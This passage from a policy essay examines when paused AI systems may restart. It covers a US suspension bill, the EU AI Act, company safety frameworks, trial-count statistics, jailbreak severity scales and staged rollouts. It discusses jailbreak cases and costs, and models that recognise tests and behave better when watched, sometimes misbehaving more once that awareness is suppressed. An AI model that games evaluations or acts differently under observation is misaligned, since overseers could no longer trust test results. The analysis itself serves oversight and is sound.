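4. **Renewal.** Each renewal lasts up to 90 days and requires a new finding, based on the facts at that time.

A model could therefore be off for 135 days before the Secretary had to renew anything. For the assistant whose shutdown costs $10 million a week, that comes to about $193 million. During the first 45 days, the developer could go to court only on constitutional grounds.

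The developer can apply to have an order lifted before it lapses, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. Every order must state the criteria for lifting it and, if a repair could remove the danger, describe that repair. The Secretary must lift the order if the model meets those criteria or if the imminent risk has gone for some other reason. The second ground protects the developer if the criteria turn out to be badly chosen. Stating the criteria in the order is close to the standard fixed in advance that Henry and Ottaviani's model supports, and it would have given Anthropic the list of conditions that it apparently never got in June.

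The Secretary could also suspend a model only for as long as a particular safeguard is missing. For example, an order might forbid a developer to offer a model unless an approved classifier is screening every request. The developer could then restart the model as soon as the classifier was running, without a second decision from the Secretary. This keeps the model off by default and still allows a quick restart, but it works only if the Secretary already knows which safeguard is good enough. If the developer could install a weak classifier and declare the condition met, it would in effect be certifying its own fix.

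Unless the Secretary provides otherwise, the suspension also covers modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs. A developer therefore could not avoid the order by retraining the model, or by making a small change and relaunching it under another name. If a repair changes the model itself, the developer must apply to have the order lifted, even if the repair is excellent.

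#### What happens if the Secretary is late

The bill sets no consequence for missing the 14-day deadline to answer an application. If the answer is late, the model stays off only until the current order lapses, so the developer waits weeks rather than indefinitely.

Missing the deadline for the hearing is more serious, because delay alone could end the department's power to keep a dangerous model off. If the developer has requested a hearing, the Secretary cannot issue a final order before deciding the case. The provisional order lapses on day 45 even if the case is undecided, and the Secretary cannot issue another for the same activity unless the facts are materially different.

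That is a poor default for this class of pause. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. If a week of use could do $1 billion of harm and a week off costs $10 million, the model should stay off when there is more than a 1% chance that the fault remains. A late hearing is no evidence that the chance is below 1%. Letting a court extend the provisional order for a week or two at a time would keep pressure on the Secretary with much less risk to the public.

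#### How much the Secretary must prove

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define this phrase, but federal contracting rules for suspending suppliers define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief. That is less than the "more likely than not" that civil courts require. A low standard makes sense here, since a 5% chance of catastrophe can justify a pause.

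The bill is less clear about who must prove that a model has been repaired. A developer that applies for an early end to the suspension will in practice have to supply the evidence, because the Secretary can refuse. But to keep the model off after the order expires, the Secretary has to find that the danger is still there. With the same inconclusive test results, a model could therefore stay off on day 60 and return to service on day 135. This arrangement is defensible if the government uses the time to run its own tests, but otherwise the model returns only because time has passed.

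#### The June case under this bill

The jailbreak would have been hard to fit into this bill too. The government would have needed an imminent, foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. Anthropic's main defence was that other models could find the same weaknesses in software. The bill excludes information that is already available elsewhere, but only if the source is not a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose model that Anthropic used for comparison. Anthropic would have done better to stress that the vulnerabilities were already publicly known. It could also have argued that help from any rival model is "publicly available", since the bill counts help with cyber weapons only if it is not publicly available.

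The bill would make its procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A future Commerce Secretary might get around this by giving a different reason, such as possible use by a foreign military. A court would have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

Most of the pauses discussed so far, including the one at the broadband company, would fall outside the bill. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that three of the bill's four kinds of "critical safety incident" require no harm. But those incidents only have to be reported, and the Secretary can suspend a model only if the much higher threshold is met.

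### The executive order, the Senate draft and state laws

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 asked AI companies to volunteer for tests of their models' hacking ability. It also sought access to those models up to 30 days before wider release, according to a CNBC story on the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's page *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). This voluntary process was for unreleased models. When officials wanted Fable 5 withdrawn ten days later, they used export controls.

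In September, senators were discussing a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could have blocked the release of some unsafe models, and a company could have challenged the decision in federal court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The senators had not settled how much power the government would get, and no text was public. The Commerce Secretary might also have been able to request proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026). That would have required the developer at least to produce evidence. By 29 September the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

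If the Senate returns to this idea, it will need to distinguish blocking a model's release from suspending a model already in use. Delaying a release by another month disappoints people waiting for the model, while a suspension can stop work the same day at hospitals and software firms that use it.

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act gives a state agency express power to suspend a model. Both laws rely mainly on published safety plans, incident reports and fines. California could stop Cruise's robotaxis because the company needed vehicle permits, but most chatbots don't need a permit.

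The FRONTIER Act as introduced would override parts of both laws. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists them and an Illinois law as laws the bill targets. According to the revised summary in November, the bill would instead let states keep stricter rules.

### The EU AI Act

Under Article 20 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must immediately repair the system, disable it, withdraw it from sale or recall it if the provider has reason to think it breaks the rules. A business that uses the system must suspend use if it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

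Under the EU AI Act, a company generally does not need an authority's permission to restart a system it paused voluntarily. But a substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. For many high-risk systems, the provider does this assessment itself. A large repair may therefore involve more paperwork than a small one, without anyone outside the company reviewing either.

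Under Article 79, a national market surveillance authority must evaluate an AI system if it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority tells the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company fails to do so, the authority can restrict the system or take it off the national market, and must notify the European Commission and the other member states.

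Under an unusual rule in the Act, the measure counts as justified if neither the Commission nor any other national authority objects within three months. The period is 30 days for practices that the Act bans outright, such as AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities to cause them serious harm. Silence from authorities in other countries, who may know little about the case, therefore confirms the pause instead of ending it. For example, if a French authority stops a recruitment system and its counterparts are too busy to look at the file, the French decision stands and the other countries have to take suitable restrictive measures of their own.

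An objection triggers the Article 81 procedure. The Commission consults the company and the national authority, and has six months from the original notification to decide, about as long as an average publicly announced clinical hold. If it finds the measure unjustified, the authority must withdraw it. The Act does not specify what happens if the Commission misses its deadline, so a company would have to assume that the measure remained in force.

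Under Article 80, a company cannot avoid these duties by labelling its system low-risk. An authority that disagrees with the label can evaluate the system and require the company to comply. If a system meets every requirement but is still dangerous, the authority can also order the company to remove the danger. This power is useful when an AI system has been paused, because complete documents are weak evidence that a leak has stopped.

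For general-purpose models such as Claude or GPT, the Commission itself can request under Article 93 that a provider reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider that refuses. Before making a request, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Anthropic's promises to the Commerce Department served a similar purpose, but Article 93 requires a formal decision, which makes it easier to tell when the case is over.

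The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Most duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start the same day, but EU lawmakers have moved to postpone them to December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. For now, a data leak from a billing assistant in Europe is more likely to be dealt with by a data protection authority, as ChatGPT was in Italy, than under these rules. EU data protection law lets the authority ban the processing of personal data, temporarily or permanently, but sets no general timetable for restarting.

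### What companies have promised

Most of the large AI developers have published frontier safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle their models' most dangerous abilities. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. One of the most common gaps was the lack of a stated level of ability at which the company would pause development, and a company without one is unlikely to have decided how it would restart.

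Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once included a restart rule. Under the 2025 version, if Anthropic found that a model needed stronger safeguards and could not reduce the risk by other means, it would withdraw the model and offer customers a weaker one. It could bring the original model back once it met the required standard. The model would stay off by default until then, but Anthropic itself would decide whether the standard had been met.

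In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with one that made weaker promises about pausing on its own. It argued that stopping alone does little good if less careful competitors carry on. That argument is weaker for withdrawing a product than for halting development, because taking down an assistant that leaks data makes Anthropic's own customers safer whatever its competitors do.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework requires adequate safeguards before the company releases a model with "High" abilities in areas such as biology or computer security. If a model reaches the next level, "Critical", OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified the safeguards and security the model would need. An internal safety group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but OpenAI's leadership decides. The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements, under certain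 conditions, if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection.

Google's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, requires an internal governance body to accept a safety case before the public can use a model that has reached one of the framework's danger thresholds. A safety case is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.

These rules were written mainly for first releases, and applying them to a restart takes some guesswork. They require approval, but the approver works for the company that loses money during the pause. They also set no deadline for the decision.

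The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives more direct advice in the playbook for its AI Risk Management Framework. It suggests that organisations decide in advance what would make them deactivate a system, then investigate the root cause afterwards and keep the evidence. It also suggests that they set criteria for redeploying updated components and retire any that cannot meet them. The advice is voluntary, and NIST lets each organisation choose its own criteria. The broadband company would know that it needed a test for leaks, but not how many conversations without a leak would be enough.

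### Two early proposals

In 2023, O'Brien and his co-authors proposed that developers prepare a range of "deployment corrections", from limits on particular users to a full shutdown. Developers would treat these like any other emergency procedure, with steps for preparing, monitoring, acting, and then recovering and learning from the incident. The AI Kill Switch Act uses almost the same term, a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", and many of the same measures. Its sponsors adopted much of the shutdown part but included no procedure for recovery.

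The proposal depends on the developer keeping control of the model, and the developer loses that control once people have downloaded the weights. Rep. Ted Lieu told CNBC in August that his bill, as written, would not affect open-weight models, according to his office.

In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett (2023) addressed the worry about less careful competitors. Suppose one developer's new model fails a safety test because it can plan attacks on power stations. Under their scheme, that developer pauses certain work on the model, and other developers are notified and pause related work too, since their own models may soon have the same ability. The developers then study the danger and take precautions, and each resumes only when it reaches agreed safety thresholds.

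Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organise pauses among AI developers. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with each other, or all hire the same auditor and accept its conditions. A government could also legally require them to pause. In all four versions, the pause continues until someone decides that the developer has reached the threshold for restarting, and the main difference is who decides. An auditor's or regulator's decision would be more convincing than that of a developer judging itself or a group of competitors judging one another.

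Competing companies that agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law. Such an agreement gives customers less choice and may raise prices, which is what laws against cartels are supposed to prevent. Good intentions may not be a defence in the United States. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

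One reply to antitrust concerns is that an agreement to a narrow pause after a failed safety test is very different from price fixing, and that courts can consider its benefits to competition and consumers. This may be right, but a company's lawyers will not want to risk a lawsuit to find out. A legal duty to pause is safer for the companies, because they would be obeying the law instead of agreeing with each other. Using a shared auditor carries a level of legal risk between the two, since competitors can also collude through an intermediary.

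The restart rule also affects the antitrust risk. If every developer must keep its model off until all of them are ready, a company that finishes its repair early must stay out of the market until its competitors finish, and the slowest has little reason to hurry. Letting each developer return as soon as an independent tester confirms that its own model meets the published criteria restricts competition much less. It protects the public just as well, provided that one company's model does not become more dangerous because another's has returned.

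## Restart criteria and the tests that can meet them

Restart criteria should specify what a developer has to build and let an outsider check whether the developer has succeeded. A criterion such as "fix the leak" does neither, because people can disagree about whether the leak has stopped. A usable set of criteria has ten parts.

| Part | Evidence that meets it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Cause found | A specific fault that explains every known incident | There were two faults and engineers found one |
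| Failure reproduced | The unrepaired system fails again in a test | The failure is too rare, or needs live data |
| Fix shown to stop it | The repaired system passes the same test | Too few trials, or trials unlike real use |
| No new failures | Results on the usual tests before and after the repair | The repair breaks something nobody tested |
| Independent check | An outsider repeats the tests and adds others | The outsider sees only what the developer supplies |
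| Remaining risk | A limit on how often and how badly the system may fail, against a named baseline | The baseline is vague or keeps moving |
| Staged restart | Results within set limits at each step | A step is too small or too short to reveal the fault |
| Triggers for a new pause | Written limits and a monitor that can detect a breach | Nobody is watching, or harmless noise sets off the alarm |
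| Deadline for the decision | A date, and a rule for a missed date | The authority refuses on the last day to be safe |
| Published reasons | A record of who decided, on what evidence and conditions | The reasons are too general to guide the next developer |

### Finding the cause and testing the repair

Engineers should reproduce a failure before they test the repair. Otherwise they can't tell whether their test would detect the fault. Suppose the unrepaired billing assistant sends a wrong invoice once in 500 requests. It would handle 3,000 requests in a row without an error only about 0.25% of the time, so an error-free run after the repair is strong evidence that it worked. But if the fault appears once in 10,000 requests, the unrepaired assistant would pass the same test 74% of the time.

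Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes a similar point about red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. A failure to find a weakness is hard to interpret unless the testers have tried the same procedure on a model known to have that weakness. Kaur says that developers often build such models, but almost none report how often the procedure worked on them. After a pause, the developer already has a suitable model if it kept a copy of the version it switched off.

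How often acceptable systems fail the test matters too. Suppose a round of attacks gets a harmful answer from 90% of faulty systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If the chance of a fault was 20% beforehand, a round that finds nothing lowers it to 2.7%. If the attacks succeed against 85% of acceptable systems instead of 10%, finding nothing lowers it only to 14%.

Some failures never reappear, and the criteria need a fallback for them. The billing assistant could return without access to account records, for instance.

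Engineers can also inspect some repairs directly. If the database is set to release only the logged-in customer's records, they can check that rule without sampling thousands of conversations. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes statistical certificates for AI and contrasts them with formal verification, which can prove a property outright. A statistical certificate always leaves some chance that the true failure rate is above the certified limit, while a proof covers only the property that someone thought to check.

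The tests should cover more than the model. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 35*, part of an Australian government standard, requires agencies to check the code, model, data and related components before an AI system goes live. Such a check might have found the open databases behind the Sears bots.

A repair or upgrade can improve one behaviour and worsen another, so a test of only the improved behaviour would miss the decline. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 resisted hidden malicious instructions better than any earlier Claude model on one external benchmark. But it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did.

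An independent tester should keep some tests secret. If a developer trains a classifier on examples of a jailbreak and then tests it on the same examples, a high score may mean only that the classifier has memorised them. The tester should also judge how serious any failures are. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* criticises the current system, in which developers grade jailbreak reports themselves by opaque rules.

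### How many trials are enough

A safeguard that lets 1% of attempts through has a 0.99^n chance of blocking n independent attempts in a row. That chance first drops below 5% when n is 299, so a developer that runs 299 independent trials without a failure can claim with 95% confidence that the safeguard works at least 99% of the time. The 95% is not the probability that the safeguard is that reliable, which also depends on how likely the repair was to work in the first place.

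Rarer failures take many more trials to rule out. Kaur calculates that it takes 2,995 clean trials to rule out a 0.1% failure rate and 29,956 to rule out a 0.01% rate. By the "rule of three", the highest plausible failure rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of clean trials.

The right target depends on how much people use the system. If customers ask the billing assistant for 100,000 invoices a day, a 1% leak rate would mean 1,000 wrong invoices a day. The company can automate its test requests, so it could run 300,000 trials and, if none leaked, bring the limit down to one in 100,000. Running that many trials is much harder when each one takes a skilled person hours.

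A failure during the test raises the number of trials needed. For the same 99% claim, a developer needs 473 trials if one fails, 628 if two fail and 773 if three fail. For a looser standard, a 5% failure rate at 90% confidence, *CORE-RL* (2026) reports 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three.

The developer has to choose its plan beforehand. If it plans 299 trials, sees one failure and then decides to continue to 473, a safeguard that lets 1% through has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

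Demanding a perfect run also rejects many good repairs. A safeguard that lets through only 0.1% of attempts, ten times better than required, would fail the 299-trial test 26% of the time. A 773-trial test that allows up to three failures would pass that safeguard about 99% of the time and protect the public equally well against a bad one, so the longer test is often worth the developer's money.

The criteria should also name the formula. *Bounding the Black Box* uses Hoeffding's inequality, a more cautious formula that would require about 15,000 clean trials for the same 99% claim. The paper acknowledges that such caution could lead developers to retrain or abandon models that are safe enough.

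All these figures assume independent trials, but testers often write a few attacks and reword each one many times. In Kaur's example, each attack has 25 versions, and their results have a modest correlation of 0.1. Each trial is then worth about 0.29 of an independent one, so the developer would need roughly 1,000 trials instead of 299.

A developer also has to say what it counted. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that nobody can interpret a reported failure rate of 0% without knowing the number of trials and how the testers chose them. Even a precise count can mislead. Anthropic reported that an older model, Claude 2, gave a harmful response to four of 328 prompts. Kaur notes that the testers collected five responses to each prompt, so the report doesn't give the share of responses that were harmful, which is what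 matters to users.

The choice of 95% is a convention, and it should depend on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur imagines a regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. This regulator needs 915 clean trials to distinguish a 1% harm rate from a 0.5% one, and about 92,000 if both rates are a hundredth as large.

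### What a pass rate leaves out

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. A block that works 99% of the time therefore stops most casual misuse but may not stop a persistent attacker. The operator can cut the chance of a success per account to about 5% by suspending accounts after five blocked attempts, but this helps only if new accounts are hard to open.

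In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a small model from 2023, and it refused them all. They then repeated each request 100 times in the same words, and an AI judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. Some of the answers were incoherent, and a current model might do much better, but the first result alone would have been badly misleading.

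The formula is only a guide because real attempts are rarely independent. Repeating the same question may fail every time, while an attacker who learns from each refusal may succeed sooner than it predicts. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that testers fix the number of attempts before they start and report how the success rate grows with each attempt.

The pass rate also depends on how the answers are judged. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks written in languages that appear rarely in training data. A program that searched for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of those attacks as successful, while the AI judge counted 2.7%. Many answers contained no refusal because the model had only translated the request back into English. A restart authority should name the judge in its criteria and have people check a sample of the verdicts.

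Whether a system should restart also depends on how much harm each failure does. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a week on each of two systems, and each system blocks 99% of them, so ten a week succeed. On the first system, a successful attempt gives the attacker information from a textbook and does $1,000 of harm, or $10,000 a week. On the second, it gives the attacker a working weapon against hospital computers and does $100 million of harm, or $1 billion a week. If keeping either system paused costs $10 million a week, the first should restart and the second should not, although their pass rates are identical. The second would have to block 99.99% of attempts to break even, and demonstrating that takes about 30,000 clean trials. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) likewise concludes that a clean result limits the risk only in combination with a model of what failures cost.

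Finally, attackers invent new methods, and past tests can't cover a method nobody had yet tried, however many attempts they included. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, 198,000 attempts against one of Anthropic's defences had failed by January 2026 to produce a universal jailbreak, one that works for many kinds of request. The next month, the UK's AI Security Institute developed a stronger method of attack. In April the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. That was a different developer's model, so the result for Anthropic's defence may still stand.

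### Grading a jailbreak's severity

When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks that help with hacking. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, has four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack it helps with.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little work and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a real attack.
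- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

The scores on the four axes add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many hacking tasks is rated CJS-4, and a harmless database-attack example from common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

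An assessor may raise the calculated level but not lower it. Reasons to raise it include that a narrow jailbreak can still produce something disastrous, such as an unknown flaw in widely used software, that no quick repair exists, or that attackers could combine the jailbreak with another one. The rule stops a developer from arguing its own score down. But it also makes it easy for an official who fears blame to be too cautious, and gives a developer no way to correct a score that is too high. Requiring written reasons for any increase would help a little.

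A later assessment can still produce a lower level, because capability gain depends on what else is available. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw just before then would have given attackers a large capability gain. A model that finds it today gives them none, because every security scanner already finds it.

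The June jailbreak would presumably rate CJS-0 on Anthropic's account, which was that weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. Officials thought the jailbreak had unlocked far more. The scale would have narrowed the dispute to one axis, but the two sides would still have needed to share their test results to settle it. Summaries can also leave out less severe jailbreaks. Anthropic said in September that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. That statement would be true even if Anthropic knew of a CJS-3 jailbreak.

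CNAS proposes different axes for grading jailbreaks. Universality and diffusion roughly match breadth and discoverability. "Unlocks" measures how dangerous the resulting content is, and "depth" measures whether the jailbreak works for one reply, a whole conversation or a long autonomous task. CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and grade it. That would remove the developer's conflict of interest, but some conflict would remain if the Commerce Department ordered a pause and then relied only on CAISI, its own testing centre, to grade the danger.

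### Should other models set the baseline?

The argument for comparing a paused model with its rivals, which arose in connection with Fable 5, is that a pause protects almost nobody if attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

The argument against comparing a system's risk with that of models already available is that total risk can rise without any developer being responsible for it. Suppose existing models create a 1% yearly chance of a major attack, and each new release raises that chance by a tenth of its current level. Each increase looks minor, but after ten releases the chance is 2.6%. Two developers could also excuse the same fault by pointing to each other's models.

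The comparison should at least reflect what attackers can actually get. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for four models. A jailbreak that worked in every area tested cost $58 for Grok 4.5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and put the cost above $14,000, though it warned that this was "not a certificate of safety". If an attacker can get Grok's help with a particular attack for $58, keeping Fable 5 off does little to stop that attack. The low cost of jailbreaking Grok is also a good reason to make its developer improve its safeguards.

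Developers may change what they allow as the baseline changes, and a reason for a pause can quickly become an ordinary feature. By September, Anthropic was letting all Fable 5.1 users look for vulnerabilities in source code, which the June jailbreak had made Fable 5 do, while still blocking more dangerous uses. This may be sensible, since defenders need to find flaws before they can repair them.

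Other models seem the right baseline for deciding whether a system should restart, as long as somebody also tracks the total risk. The authority should set a fixed comparison date, list the models it used and record how dangerous the capability is in absolute terms. If several models have the same serious fault, the authority should deal with them together. The FRONTIER Act excludes other foundation models from the comparison, which prevents the baseline from drifting upward but could keep a model off when doing so protects nobody.

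### Models that recognise a test

A test is weaker evidence if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell test transcripts from real use. Given one of each, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of the three closed-source developers did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models studied represented test prompts and real ones differently.

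Recognising a test does not always change what a model does. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they remark on being tested, and Nayan and colleagues found that noticing a test and acting on it are separate abilities. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the testers measured.

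But in some cases a model's awareness of being tested clearly matters. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic suppressed this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model sometimes became more likely to misbehave. Anthropic also withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic said it did not trust the results to represent real behaviour because the model had often recognised the scenarios. *A Calibrated Instrument* reports that an outside evaluator more recently declined to issue an assessment of a model for much the same reason.

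Counting how often a model mentions being tested will miss some cases where it recognizes a test without saying so. Anthropic described evaluation awareness in Mythos 5 as "significant, and not always verbalized".

Test recognition can greatly reduce the effective sample size. If a model recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well when it does, only 60 of 300 clean trials provide any information about its behaviour with real users. The failure rate could then be as high as about 5%, instead of 1%.

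Whether a model can recognise tests matters more for some faults than for others. A wrong permission setting in a database will leak records whether or not the model believes it is being tested, so ordinary tests are fine for the broadband company's repair. The problem is much worse if the model chose to do something harmful, such as working around a restriction. The developer should then report how often the model appeared to recognise the tests, and include tests built from real past tasks. If outside testers can study the model's internal activity, they can also check whether its behaviour changes when they reduce its awareness of being tested. Cautiously returning the system to real use provides evidence that no artificial test can.

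### Restarting in steps

Suppose customers request 100,000 invoices a day, and the broadband company restores its assistant to a random 1% of customers, then 10%, then everyone, with each step lasting at least three days. Software checks that the name on every invoice matches that of the customer who requested it. Two requests in 1,000 normally lead to a less serious error, such as an invoice for the wrong month.

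| Customers | Requests in three days | Leak rate the step would reveal with 95% probability | Leaks allowed | Lesser errors expected | Stop if lesser errors exceed | Rise in lesser errors it would probably reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 6 | 12 | Threefold |
| 10% | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 60 | 80 | By half |
| 100% | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 600 | 660 | By 15% |

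If the leak rate were 1 in 1,000, restoring the assistant to everyone would send out about 100 wrong invoices on the first day, while restoring it to 1% of customers would send out about one. But the 1% step has only a 26% chance of revealing a leak rate of 1 in 10,000, so a clean result is only a reason to try the next step.

The limits on lesser errors are high enough that an assistant working normally would exceed each one by chance about 1% of the time or less. If the company instead stopped the first step at seven errors, just above the expected six, it would stop a normal assistant about 39% of the time.

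A step also has to last longer than it takes to notice a failure. If the company relied on complaints and customers took a week to make them, it would discover a leak in the 1% step only after everyone had the assistant back. A fault that appears only during the monthly billing run will also go unnoticed if all the steps fall between two runs.

Restoring access to random groups of users in steps works less well against jailbreaks. If 50 users can break a safeguard, a random 1% of users has about a 40% chance of including at least one of them. For jailbreaks, it makes more sense to start with users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked, as the Commerce Department did with Mythos 5, and to pay outside experts to attack the system.

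Someone must also be ready to stop the restart. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 36* recommends an automatic return to the last stable version after critical failures that the agency running the system has defined in advance. A person decides how to respond to other failures. If the last stable version had the same fault, as it may after a pause, the system should be switched off automatically instead.

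### Sample criteria for the broadband company

These criteria apply the ten parts to the leak of 1 March. The national data protection authority would attach them to its order. The records it must publish at the end follow a form suggested in the Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix I*, guidance for American justice agencies that already use AI.

**Conditions for restarting the billing assistant**

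1. **Cause.** The company identifies the fault, when it began and every customer whose data it exposed.
2. **Reproduction.** Using invented customer records, the company makes a saved copy of the old system leak again and reports how often it does so. If it cannot, the assistant may return only without access to account records.
3. **Repair.** The database refuses to release any record that does not belong to the logged-in customer. The repaired system answers 300,000 automated requests, based on real customers' wording, without a leak. The company files the results of every test it ran, including failures.
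4. **No new failures.** The share of billing questions that the assistant answers correctly is no more than one percentage point lower than before the pause.
5. **Independent check.** A tester chosen by the authority and paid by the company inspects the databases and repeats the tests with requests that the company has not seen.
6. **Remaining risk.** The tests show with 95% confidence that at most one invoice in 100,000 goes to the wrong customer. The company compares this with the error rate of its human staff over the past year.
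7. **Staged restart.** The assistant returns to 1%, 10% and then 100% of customers, within the limits in the table above. The 10% step includes a monthly billing run.
8. **New pause.** One confirmed leak switches the assistant off automatically. If lesser errors exceed the limit, a named manager stops the rollout and reports to the authority within 24 hours. The company tells the authority before it changes the repair.
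9. **Deadline.** The authority has two working days to say whether anything is missing from the company's file, and five more to decide. If it misses the second deadline, the company may begin the 1% step but may not go further without approval.
10. **Published reasons.** The authority publishes its decision, the official responsible, the evidence, any conditions and the date of the next review. It leaves out personal data and details that would help an attacker.
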